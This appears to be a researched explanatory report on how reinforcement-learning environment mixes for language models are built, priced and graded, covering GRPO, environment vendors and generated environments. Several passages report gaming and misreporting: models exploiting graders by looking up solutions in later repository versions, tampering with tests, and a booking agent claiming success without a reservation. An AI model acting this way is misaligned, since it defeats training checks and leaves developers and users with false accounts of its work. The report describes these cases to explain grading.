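# Reinforcement-learning environment mixes for language models: how they are assembled and which skills and dispositions they train together

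## Environments, tasks, graders and what an environment mix is

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries something and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, go through this stage late in their training. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and then usually learns to imitate example answers. During reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts and is scored on whether they succeed.

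An environment is the setting in which a model attempts a task. To fix a bug, the model needs a code repository and a machine to run the code on. To book a flight, it needs an airline's website or a convincing copy of one. A large training run uses many environments, and the environment mix, or portfolio, is the set of environments in a run together with the share of training each one gets. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, describe making environments and tasks as a key bottleneck for further gains in capability. The mix also determines which behavior earns a reward, and how often, so it may shape a model's habits as well as its abilities.

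### One coding task, from prompt to weight update

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example task in which a model must fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The example explains how to test models, but developers can also use the same prompt, software and checks to train them.

Each attempt starts from an identical copy of the repository, usually inside a container that isolates it from other attempts. The prompt describes the flaw. The model can only produce text, so it acts by writing requests in an agreed format, such as requests to read a file, change certain lines or run the tests. Software called the harness carries out each request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next one. A complete attempt, called a rollout, ends when the model stops or reaches a limit.

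The grader for this task then runs. It consists mainly of unit tests, which are short programs that each check one behaviour. One test submits an empty password and checks that it is refused, and another submits no password value at all. Coding tasks commonly also rerun tests that passed before the model's edits, so a fix that breaks something else fails. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The tests check the software after the attempt, not the model's account of it. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a booking agent that announces a successful booking when the database may or may not contain a reservation.

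One score is not enough to learn from, so the training system runs the same task several times. The attempts differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. The training algorithm changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make tokens from the better attempts more probable and tokens from the worse ones less probable. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a run with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

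### The group-relative advantage

To set how strongly each rollout counts, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older Proximal Policy Optimization relied on a second network that learned to predict the model's expected score, and it measured each attempt against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares attempts at the same task with one another. For a group of rollouts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of rollout i is:

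Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens, a negative one lowers it, and other terms in the formula limit the size of a single update.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the login task and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Two rewards lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is 0.1875 and the standard deviation, its square root, is 0.433. Each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight values sum to zero. Other results for a group of eight follow in the same way:

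| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so the formula in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are then zero, and the weights do not change. Such a group gives the model no contrast between success and failure to learn from. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for pass-or-fail rewards the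 standard deviation also multiplies the whole update from a task, so a task with an even split of passes and failures gets the largest multiplier.

Unanimous groups, which are all passes or all failures, are common. If a model passes a task with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. At a pass rate of 5%, that is about 66% for eight rollouts and about 4% for 64. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. Training also makes unanimous groups more common. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the number of prompts with a perfect pass rate kept rising as the model improved. Its method draws extra prompts and discards the unanimous ones until the batch is full. When this step was added to a system that already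 had the paper's other changes, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that doing so weights questions unequally by difficulty, and proposes a variant without it. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a task the model passes in one of eight attempts gets about 66% of the weight of a task it passes half the time under GRPO, and about 44% under the variant. The choice of formula therefore changes how much a hard environment counts within a mix.

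Graders can give partial credit. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents an environment of 1,200 training tasks about broken configurations for GPU training jobs, whose grader recomputes the correct values and gives partial credit for each objective. Partial credit can give different scores to eight attempts that all fall short, but it helps only if the scores do differ. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that giving most rollouts in a group the same score shrinks the training signal towards zero, however many of them were wrong.

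### Environment, task, grader and harness

In the login example, the environment is the copy of the repository, the operating system it runs on and the actions the model can take. The task is one objective in that environment, with its prompt and its grader, the program or model that scores an attempt. One environment can hold many tasks. Barber and Denain report that a simulated spreadsheet program might support hundreds, while a coding environment often holds just one because setting up another repository is fairly cheap. Most mathematics problems need no environment in this sense, since the model uses no tools.

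The industry uses the word "environment" in different ways. The survey by Li and colleagues follows the older reinforcement-learning convention of putting the reward function inside the environment. Prime Intellect, which hosts a public hub of environments, at first defined an environment as a dataset of tasks, a harness and a scoring function. *verifiers v1*, a July 2026 rewrite of the company's software, splits the environment into a set of tasks, a harness and a runtime (the machine or container where the rollout takes place).

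"Harness" is the least settled of these terms. *ClawLoop* (2026) uses it for the sandbox in which the model operates, and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) extends it to the runnable state and the verifiers. *EnvHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and places the environment outside the agent. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the program that orchestrates the model's calls and that developers can change while the weights stay fixed. This narrow sense is the useful one for thinking about mixes, because a developer can then run the same tasks under different harnesses and compare the results.

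A task also has to be sound before a model can learn from it. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires every grader to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference solution. This catches some broken tasks, but a grader can pass both checks and still test for something other than what the instruction asks, so the system tests the graders again in a separate stage. Anthropic gives an example of a flawed task from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. An audit found that a prompt could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location.

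### Where the reward comes from

A verifiable reward comes from applying a fixed check to the model's output. For mathematics, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer in a box and compared it with the known answer. For code, it ran the model's program against test cases. According to Anthropic, such checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form.

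They also miss anything nobody wrote a test for. The unit tests in the login task do not check whether the repair is readable, so Anthropic's sketch adds a rubric judge, a language model that scores the work against written criteria. Such judges can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run, and developers need to calibrate them against human experts.

A reward model also scores answers, but it learns its standard from examples during its own training, whereas a rubric judge receives its standard as text. *DeepSeek-R1* describes one reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and one for safety, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Another DeepSeek model generated the helpfulness preferences by comparing each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised.

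DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. For the same reason, it used preference rewards in only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage. Models can also exploit fixed checks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model may look up the solution or find it in later versions of the repository. If such a rollout is one of two that pass in a group of eight, GRPO gives it the same advantage, +1.73, as a rollout that actually fixes the bug.

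### The dimensions of a mix

DeepSeek's last stage already used a small mix, in which fixed rules graded mathematics, code and logic, and reward models graded general requests. Larger mixes differ in which domains they cover and in the share each environment gets. Li and colleagues sort environments into eight domains, including graphical interfaces, web research, games, tool use and code. An environment's nominal share is its share of the prompts, which can differ from its effective share, its share of the prompts that produce a learning signal.

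A task's difficulty depends on the model. It is usually measured by the pass rate, the share of rollouts on the task that succeed, which changes during training. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one person suggested that a developer might retire a task at a pass rate of around 70%. Realism is harder to measure. A copy of a website can behave like the original, but one laboratory researcher complained that many copies are too buggy to be useful. Tasks range in length from a single answer to a chain of actions across several applications. Environments also differ in their harness and type of reward.

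These features tend to occur together. Mathematics tasks need no tools and have answers that a program can check, while office tasks may need long sequences of actions, simulated applications and a judge for the parts that tests don't cover. A developer who adds office tasks to a mix of mathematics tasks therefore changes the domain, the length, the harness and perhaps the reward type at once, so any of these could cause a later change in the model.

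### Skills, dispositions and how they change together

A skill is something a model is able to do, such as finding the flaw in the login code. A disposition is how it tends to behave across situations, such as whether it admits that a test still fails or keeps to the files its instructions allow it to touch. A model may be able to rewrite the tests instead of the code but rarely do so.

Higher scores do not always mean that a model has learned a new skill. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning made the majority answer among many samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. DeepSeek interpreted this as the model becoming more reliable at what it could already do. The result comes from a small model with 7 billion weights in early 2024 and may not hold for later and larger runs.

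Transfer is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another, and it can be positive or negative. After training on about 144,000 questions related to two English mathematics collections, the same DeepSeek model also improved on Chinese mathematics tests, which is a modest case of positive transfer. Co-development is a looser term for two skills or dispositions changing together under the same training. One may have carried over to the other, or the mix may have rewarded both directly. For example, a model that becomes better at programming and more inclined to tamper with tests during one run shows co-development, whether or not the two changes are related.

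### From games and physics engines to agentic tasks

Before applying reinforcement learning to language models, researchers used it to train programs in games and in physics engines such as MuJoCo, where a simulated body learns to move. Environments built around language followed. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) names TextWorld (2019), ALFWorld (2021) and WebShop (2022) as early environments for text, embodied and web tasks, respectively.

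Reinforcement learning for chatbots mostly took a different form, training on human preferences. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model given a list of written principles did part of the comparing. Barber and Denain note that people in the field tend to treat these methods as a separate category, with less emphasis on tools and environments.

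The current wave of reinforcement learning for language models began in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. OpenAI disclosed little about the training, but in January 2025 DeepSeek published far more about its own models, including how it trained R1-Zero with fixed rules as the only source of reward. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The full R1 went through further training stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, argues that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

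During 2025 laboratories extended the method to agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with tools. Some of these tasks were modelled on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real code repositories, and WebArena, which checks whether a model has brought a website into the right state. Barber and Denain's interviewees say that coding environments have since become more like an engineer's actual working setup, with an issue tracker and a code editor. They also expect strong growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

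### Kinds of evidence

Outsiders rarely see the mix behind a frontier model, so most of what they know about the effects of mixes is indirect. Interviews and market reports give second-hand accounts of what laboratories buy and worry about, but don't show how the purchases affected any model. Some developers publish engineering reports that describe their methods and sometimes the proportions of the mix. Theorists can derive the consequences of an update rule such as GRPO, but the results hold only if their assumptions do. Controlled experiments, which change one feature of a mix and keep the rest fixed, provide the best evidence on cause and effect, though most use models far smaller than the commercial ones. Researchers can also observe the production models that people use, but many parts of training change between versions, so it is hard to trace a new behavior to any one of them.

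## Interviews and market reports on how laboratories obtain environments

Most public knowledge of the trade in environments comes from people who build them, sell them or invest in the sellers. The most detailed account is an interview study that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. They interviewed nine people by call and nine in writing, and another four sanity-checked the findings. The 18 interviewees, all anonymous, worked at environment start-ups, frontier laboratories and "neolabs", which are newer, smaller model developers such as the code-editor company Cursor. Many of the statements about prices come from founders of companies that sell environments.

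### Prices

Several interviewees said a single task costs $200 to $2,000. A founder, who sells tasks, gave that range, and a neolab researcher, a likely buyer, confirmed it. Some especially complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000, but the founder said these are rare.

The environment around the task has its own price, which depends on how closely it copies the original site or product. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel's (2026) analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says a replica of a website costs about $20,000. Barber and Denain report a figure of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, but it comes from a single interviewee.

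A laboratory can spread the cost of a copy over many tasks. If a copy costs $300,000 and each task adds $1,000, the total cost per task is $2,000 with 300 tasks and $11,000 with 30. A buyer of an expensive copy therefore has a reason to draw many tasks from it, and all of those tasks share one interface and one set of simulated records.

Contracts often come to six or seven figures a quarter. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Exclusivity also affects how much laboratories' mixes overlap, because a vendor with a non-exclusive contract can sell the same tasks, including any flaws in their graders, to several laboratories.

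### Suppliers

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups specialising in environments in January 2026. Almost all were at an early stage, with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of shopping and delivery sites, while others, such as Mechanize, focus on software engineering.

Companies that sold human-labelled data, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, now also sell environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that their main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a laboratory could hire. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes a shift around 2024 from low-skilled crowd work to teams of engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. According to Kourabi and Patel, such experts design tasks, write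 the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward, while engineers build the software around the tasks.

Turing invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, with financial records, performance reviews and office gossip, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, which draws on a report in *The Atlantic*. Another simulation is a wrongful-death lawsuit with more than 100 fictional documents. Cirrus Sleep's staff regularly burn out and rarely take time off. The report raises the concern that models could pick up unhealthy workplace norms from such material, but offers no evidence that any have.

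Laboratories also build environments themselves, which saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential. In fields such as AI research, they already employ the experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI was building its own human-data team at the start of 2026, and xAI had hired tutors directly since its launch. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, once one of the largest data contractors, several laboratories largely stopped using it so that Meta would not learn which data they wanted most.

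Makers of office and shopping software are another source of environments, since they know their own products' interfaces and unusual cases best. Barber and Denain list partnerships between Anthropic and the biology-software company Benchling, and between OpenAI and both Shopify and Stripe. They think these partners probably help create environments or tasks, but they do not know the terms. Other companies resist, as when Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and Google tightened limits on scraping products such as Gmail, which makes those products harder to copy. A laboratory's mix can therefore depend on which software companies cooperate and which products outsiders can imitate.

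### Open hubs and shared interfaces

Most start-ups keep their environments private, but Prime Intellect publishes its own and runs the Environments Hub, where others can share theirs. The company has also offered bounties for new environments, including versions of well-known benchmarks, questions from textbooks, and AI research tasks such as training a small language model as fast as possible. The hub's environments use Prime Intellect's verifiers library and do not need the Docker containers in which vendors often deliver environments.

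Without a shared interface, each environment needs its own connection to the training system. The start-up HUD makes tools that wrap an existing program, such as a browser or spreadsheet, in a container. A server then lists the actions available to the model and carries them out in the program. OpenEnv, an open-source project from Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face, follows the convention of older reinforcement-learning software, in which one command resets the environment and another carries out a step. Large buyers can also impose their own standards. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires its vendors to follow specific sandbox frameworks in most domains, because managing more than a dozen suppliers is costly.

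Standard interfaces make it easier to add variety to a mix, but they don't ensure that the tasks are sound. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher and Prime Intellect investor, called himself bullish on environments but bearish on reinforcement learning specifically.

### From a reported plan to the market of late 2026

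In September 2025 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Many later accounts of the market repeat the figure, including Barber and Denain's and Inside Telecom's *RL Environments Ambition the Rise of Agentic AI Companies*. These accounts all rely on that one report of a discussion, so they do not confirm that Anthropic spent the money.

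In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the investment firm Wing VC gives a much lower estimate. It puts Anthropic's annual spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments on the order of tens of millions of dollars, and expects growth of three to five times into 2026. Even a fivefold increase from $90 million would bring the total to only $450 million. The two figures may differ in scope, since Wing's leaves out other kinds of environment and any work Anthropic does itself. Wing also has a stake in the market because it led a funding round for the environment builder Bespoke Labs.

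Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI bought hundreds of website replicas to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser for the user. At $20,000 each, 300 replicas would cost $6 million. They believe OpenAI buys from fewer vendors than Anthropic but spends more on data overall.

Investors put a lot of money into suppliers in 2026. Deeptune, which simulates workplaces, raised $43 million in March and agreed four months later to be bought by Mercor, as Shao (2026) reports in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*. Patronus AI raised $50 million in June, and Bespoke Labs announced $40 million in July. Bespoke's simulated firms contain large codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads, according to Dina (2026) in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. Halluminate followed on 1 October with $30 million for financial environments, and Plato on 28 October with $16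 million for copies of jobs in customer support, accounting and healthcare administration. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, about twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

These sums measure what investors expect, not how much laboratories bought. Revenue is better evidence, but most of the figures come from the sellers. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that the company had annualized revenue in the mid eight figures, based on work already delivered and paid for. He also claimed four of the top five closed-source American laboratories as customers. In November a newer company, Arcfront, also claimed four of the five leading frontier laboratories as customers and said it had more than 1,000 environments. CIOL's *Scaler Cofounder Anshuman Singh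 Launches AI Startup Arcfront* (2026) points out that Arcfront has neither named these customers nor given details of the contracts. If both companies mean the same five laboratories and both claims are true, at least three laboratories buy from both.

Suppliers are also buying real company records, which could make simulated offices more lifelike. In September the data company micro1 offered $12.5 million for the records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, bidding against Google (Shao 2026, *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*). A month later it announced a plan to spend $1 billion in 12 months on company data for training agents, with financing from Citi and Hercules (Constantin 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*).

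Nvidia, which trains the open Nemotron models, paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in one quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's late-2026 article *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*, which relays The Information. Nvidia also bought from Turing and Scale AI, ran its own data operations and relied heavily on synthetic data. The payments covered expert data in general, and the article gives no separate figure for environments.

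| Amount | Buyer and purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion in a year | Anthropic, environments | Press report of a discussion, September 2025 |
| Tens of millions of dollars a year | Anthropic, coding and computer-use environments | Investor's estimate |
| Hundreds of replicas at about $20,000 each | OpenAI, website environments | Analysts' report of completed purchases |
| Tens of millions of dollars in a quarter | Nvidia, expert data from Mercor | Press report of completed payments |
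| Mid eight figures a year | Several laboratories, financial environments from Halluminate | Seller's claim about paid work |
| $1 billion in 12 months | micro1, company data | Company's announced plan |
| $8.95 billion in six months | Anthropic, computing for all purposes | Company's stock-market filing |

Only the last row comes from a laboratory's own accounts, and it covers spending on computing, not environments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) takes the figure from Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Even if Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments over a year, that would be about a ninth of what it spent on computing in half a year.

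### What buyers look for

Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good environment. One founder said that checking for hacks takes "many many iterations". Resistance to hacking remained a top priority even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. Sellers have started to advertise it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that Plato says it checks both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including whether the agent followed the rules. Plato has an interest in making this claim, and the article includes no test of how well the checks work.

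Buyers also want tasks of suitable difficulty, and several interviewees named a minimum pass rate of around 2% to 3%. At 2%, a group of 64 rollouts has only about a 73% chance of containing a success, so such hard tasks suit laboratories that can run large groups. A task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible, which a vendor can check by having a second expert try to solve it without seeing the answer.

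One interviewee suggested combining tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The model learns from the easier tasks first and can then start to solve some that it could not do before. Because the useful range of difficulty shifts as models improve, laboratories have to keep buying environments. Wu told Shao that the complexity of Halluminate's environments must roughly double every six to eight months, through longer chains of action, harder reasoning or more files. This is a seller's estimate of demand for its own product, but it is consistent with the fact that tasks stop producing a learning signal as models master them.

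A neolab researcher added that tasks should resemble one another and draw on common skills. If buyers choose tasks because they share skills, then they intend some improvement to occur together across domains, and this joint improvement is not by itself evidence of transfer.

Meeting these criteria at scale is difficult. Interviewees said that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them. One researcher worried about contractors who let a language model write their tasks. Such tasks could look varied while repeating that model's assumptions, and the buyer might not notice before training.

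### How commercial value shapes the mix

The move from mathematics and coding towards office work follows what customers pay for. One founder said that laboratories care about what is valuable and measurable, and that office work is both. Another interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking, and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them does not transfer as well to other abilities. The claim about transfer is a seller's impression, but experiments can test it.

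Coding environments were still in the highest demand in early 2026. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquired defunct start-ups mainly to make new tasks from their private code. Developers can also generate coding tasks automatically from public repositories. A large share of coding in a mix may therefore reflect both customer demand and how easily developers can produce tasks with tests.

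In August 2026, Halluminate gave seven frontier models 88 tasks from a simulated review of a company acquisition. Professionals had written the tasks from anonymized transactions. One involved editing a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal kept changing. The best model averaged 51%. According to Shao, models left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on outdated information. Halluminate builds environments aimed at such failures, so the next training run can target weaknesses that matter to banks.

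Commercial demand can also reward good conduct. A bank wants an agent that follows the latest instruction without changing other clauses, and that habit might be useful elsewhere. But laboratories have little commercial reason to buy environments for conduct that customers don't notice or that graders can't easily check, such as an agent admitting an error nobody would have found. This is one reason for proposals that funders or safety researchers supply environments themselves.

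Some employees of the laboratories also invest in the sellers. Bespoke Labs' backers include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Wu says Halluminate has individual investors from the same three companies. These investors may know what their employers need, and they may gain if their employers buy from a company they partly own. Neither report claims that this has affected a purchase.

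### How much a task is worth

A buyer with a fixed budget can commission a few carefully made tasks or many cheap ones. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue for carefully made tasks, based on what it costs to train on each one. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, which builds software-engineering environments, and it ends with a notice that the company is hiring engineers to build more. Mechanize would gain if laboratories accepted the argument, so the essay's assumptions deserve a close look.

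The calculation starts with the cost of one rollout. In August 2025 xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues treat that price as the value of the computing power, because a laboratory could have sold the same tokens to customers. In their experience a frontier task produced about 100,000 tokens per rollout. Epoch AI had observed that lengths were growing fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000 tokens a year later, or $7.50 per rollout. They then assumed 64 rollouts per task and five uses of each task across research and production runs:

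64 rollouts × 5 uses × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $2,400

Mechanize argues that if a laboratory spends $2,400 on computing for a task, it makes little sense to save money by paying only $100 for the task itself. It predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task. Barber and Denain also cite the $2,400 figure when they discuss prices, but they take it from Mechanize, so it is not a second estimate.

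A contributor to LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety, objected that a rollout costs only $0.10 to $1, which would lower the computing cost of the same 320 rollouts to between $32 and $320 per task. At Grok 4's price, $1 buys about 67,000 tokens, so much of the disagreement could come from different assumptions about the length of the rollouts. The top of the contributor's range is also fairly close to Mechanize's own figure of $480 for August 2025, which assumes 100,000 tokens per rollout.

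The $2,400 estimate also assumes groups of 64 rollouts, which Erdil and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported using 16 per question. With 16, the estimate falls to $600. The price of a token may also overstate the cost of producing it. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, $2,400 of tokens at list price would cost about $350 to produce. List price is still a reasonable measure for a laboratory that could sell every token it makes, and Anthropic said in its filing that demand exceeded its available computing power.

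A simple example shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose that half of all $100 tasks are sound and that every $2,000 task is. These rates are invented for illustration. With $2,400 of computing per task, the cost of each sound task is:

- cheap tasks: ($100 + $2,400) ÷ 0.5 = $5,000
- expensive tasks: $2,000 + $2,400 = $4,400

With $320 of computing, the cheap tasks cost $840 per sound task and the expensive ones $2,320. At $1,800 of computing, the two options cost the same per sound task. The example counts a flawed task only as wasted money, but a task that teaches the model to cheat would be worse. It also leaves out variety, which may favour having more tasks.

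To settle the dispute, buyers therefore also need to know how much more a model learns from a better task. Mechanize assumes that spending on tasks and on computing should rise roughly in proportion, but presents no experiment measuring that gain. The early 2026 prices of $200 to $2,000 per task were mostly still below the few thousand dollars it had predicted for later that year. Longer rollouts would strengthen Mechanize's case, while cheaper tokens or reliable automatic task generation would weaken it.

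The LessWrong discussion also raises a broader doubt about whether better environments will speed up AI progress beyond its existing trend. That trend already reflects laboratories' earlier improvements to their environments, so further improvements may only sustain it. Wu's estimate that complexity must keep doubling is consistent with this view. An unusually large jump in environment quality could still speed up progress, but rising spending alone would not show that this had happened.

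### What happens after the sale

Even an accurate list of purchases would not reveal a laboratory's mix, because buyers use environments in at least three ways: to train models by reinforcement learning, to test models, and to collect successful rollouts as examples for a model to imitate. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered those for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. A founder said that trailing laboratories tend to prefer imitation because reinforcement learning is hard to run at a large scale.

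Whether a developer uses an environment for imitation or reinforcement learning affects what the model learns. For imitation, the developer can select one good rollout and discard the rest, including any that fooled the grader, whereas reinforcement learning would also reward the ones that fooled it. Kourabi and Patel add that laboratories keep the logs of old runs and use them in earlier stages of training for new models. An environment bought for one model can therefore influence later models even if it is no longer in their reinforcement-learning mix.

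Vendors often cannot see how laboratories use their environments. When Barber and Denain asked a founder how much customers used environments for reinforcement learning and how much for collecting examples, the founder said that the question would be "pretty hard to answer". Vendors may not know how many rollouts a laboratory ran on an environment, what share of the training it accounted for or whether the laboratory dropped it after a trial. Kourabi and Patel believe that access to Surge's environments played a huge part in the gains of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Testing that belief would require training records from the models' developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, and ideally a comparison run without the environments.

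## Engineering reports on generated environments and disclosed mixes

In 2026 several research groups published methods for generating training environments with language models, along with their checks for broken environments and the gains from training on the rest. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a generated application at about $1 and each task inside it at about 6 cents, compared with roughly $20,000 for a human-built replica of a website.

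In their survey, Li and colleagues say that a generated environment should be correct, diverse, complex and faithful to the real system. They find that researchers have good methods for checking only correctness. They also distinguish environments that run as ordinary code from those in which a neural network produces the responses. Code responds consistently, but a person or a model has to write it first.

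### Writing an application from scratch

*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write entire practice environments for models, such as an online shop, from little more than the name of a service. Its system produced descriptions of 1,000 applications from 100 popular domain names, in areas such as shopping, travel and finance. A classifier kept only applications in which users create, change or delete records, and a similarity check removed near-duplicates.

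GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each application, which determine what the application must do. It designs a database that supports the tasks, fills it with sample records and writes tools for reading and changing them. A model in training reaches the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to software. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. When code crashes, the system returns the error to GPT-5 for correction, up to five times.

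A program compares the database before and after each rollout, and GPT-5 grades the rollout using this comparison and the transcript. A completed task earns 1, a partly completed one 0.1 and anything else 0. A badly formatted tool call ends the rollout immediately with a score of −1. Wang and colleagues kept a language model in the grader because generated software sometimes malfunctions, and a rigid check would then fail correct rollouts. They tested this choice on a 4-billion-parameter model using the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use. The model scored 54.9 before training. After training, it scored 64.5 with the combined grader, 55.7 with code alone and 51.9 with the language model alone.

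The team trained on only 526 of the environments, with 3,315 tasks, because it lacked the computing power for more. The scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCL, from 26.4 to 33.5 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and from 6.7 to 11.2 on a set of real MCP servers. None of the environments copied these tests.

The same model's score fell in one BFCL category, resistance to hallucination, from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues think the likely cause is their format rule, which always encourages tool use and penalises refusals. The environments also contain no situation in which the model should refuse. The 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models barely changed in this category, so the evidence is weak, but the drop illustrates how a mix could shift a disposition that nobody meant to train.

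The environments leave out logging in, clicking through pages and talking to a user. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspected 100 of them and found bugs in 74% and 83% respectively, though many affected only unusual inputs. They judged that bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible to complete.

Blocked tasks are hard to tell apart from difficult ones. The same two models both failed about 31% of the tasks, based on the rates Wang and colleagues give for each level of difficulty. If 12% to 14% of all tasks are blocked, broken software could explain roughly two in five of these failures.

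### Starting from existing tasks

EnvScaler starts with tasks that other researchers collected and uses a language model to infer what kind of application each one requires. A request to move a flight, for example, requires a booking system. The model then writes the application as a single Python program that stores the records and has one function for each tool.

Two language-model agents test the program for 100 rounds. One calls the tools without seeing their code, and sometimes makes a deliberate mistake, such as asking to delete a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the code, the response and the change in the records, and decides whether the tool behaved properly. EnvScaler discards any application that passes fewer than 85% of the rounds. Testing accounts for three-quarters of the cost of each application. Song and colleagues ended up with 191 applications.

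For each application, the system generates the starting records before the tasks, because a model can't cancel an order that isn't in the database. It breaks each task into conditions and writes a short function that checks each condition against the final records. The reward is the share of conditions met, so a model can take any route to the right result. The collection has about 7,000 tasks.

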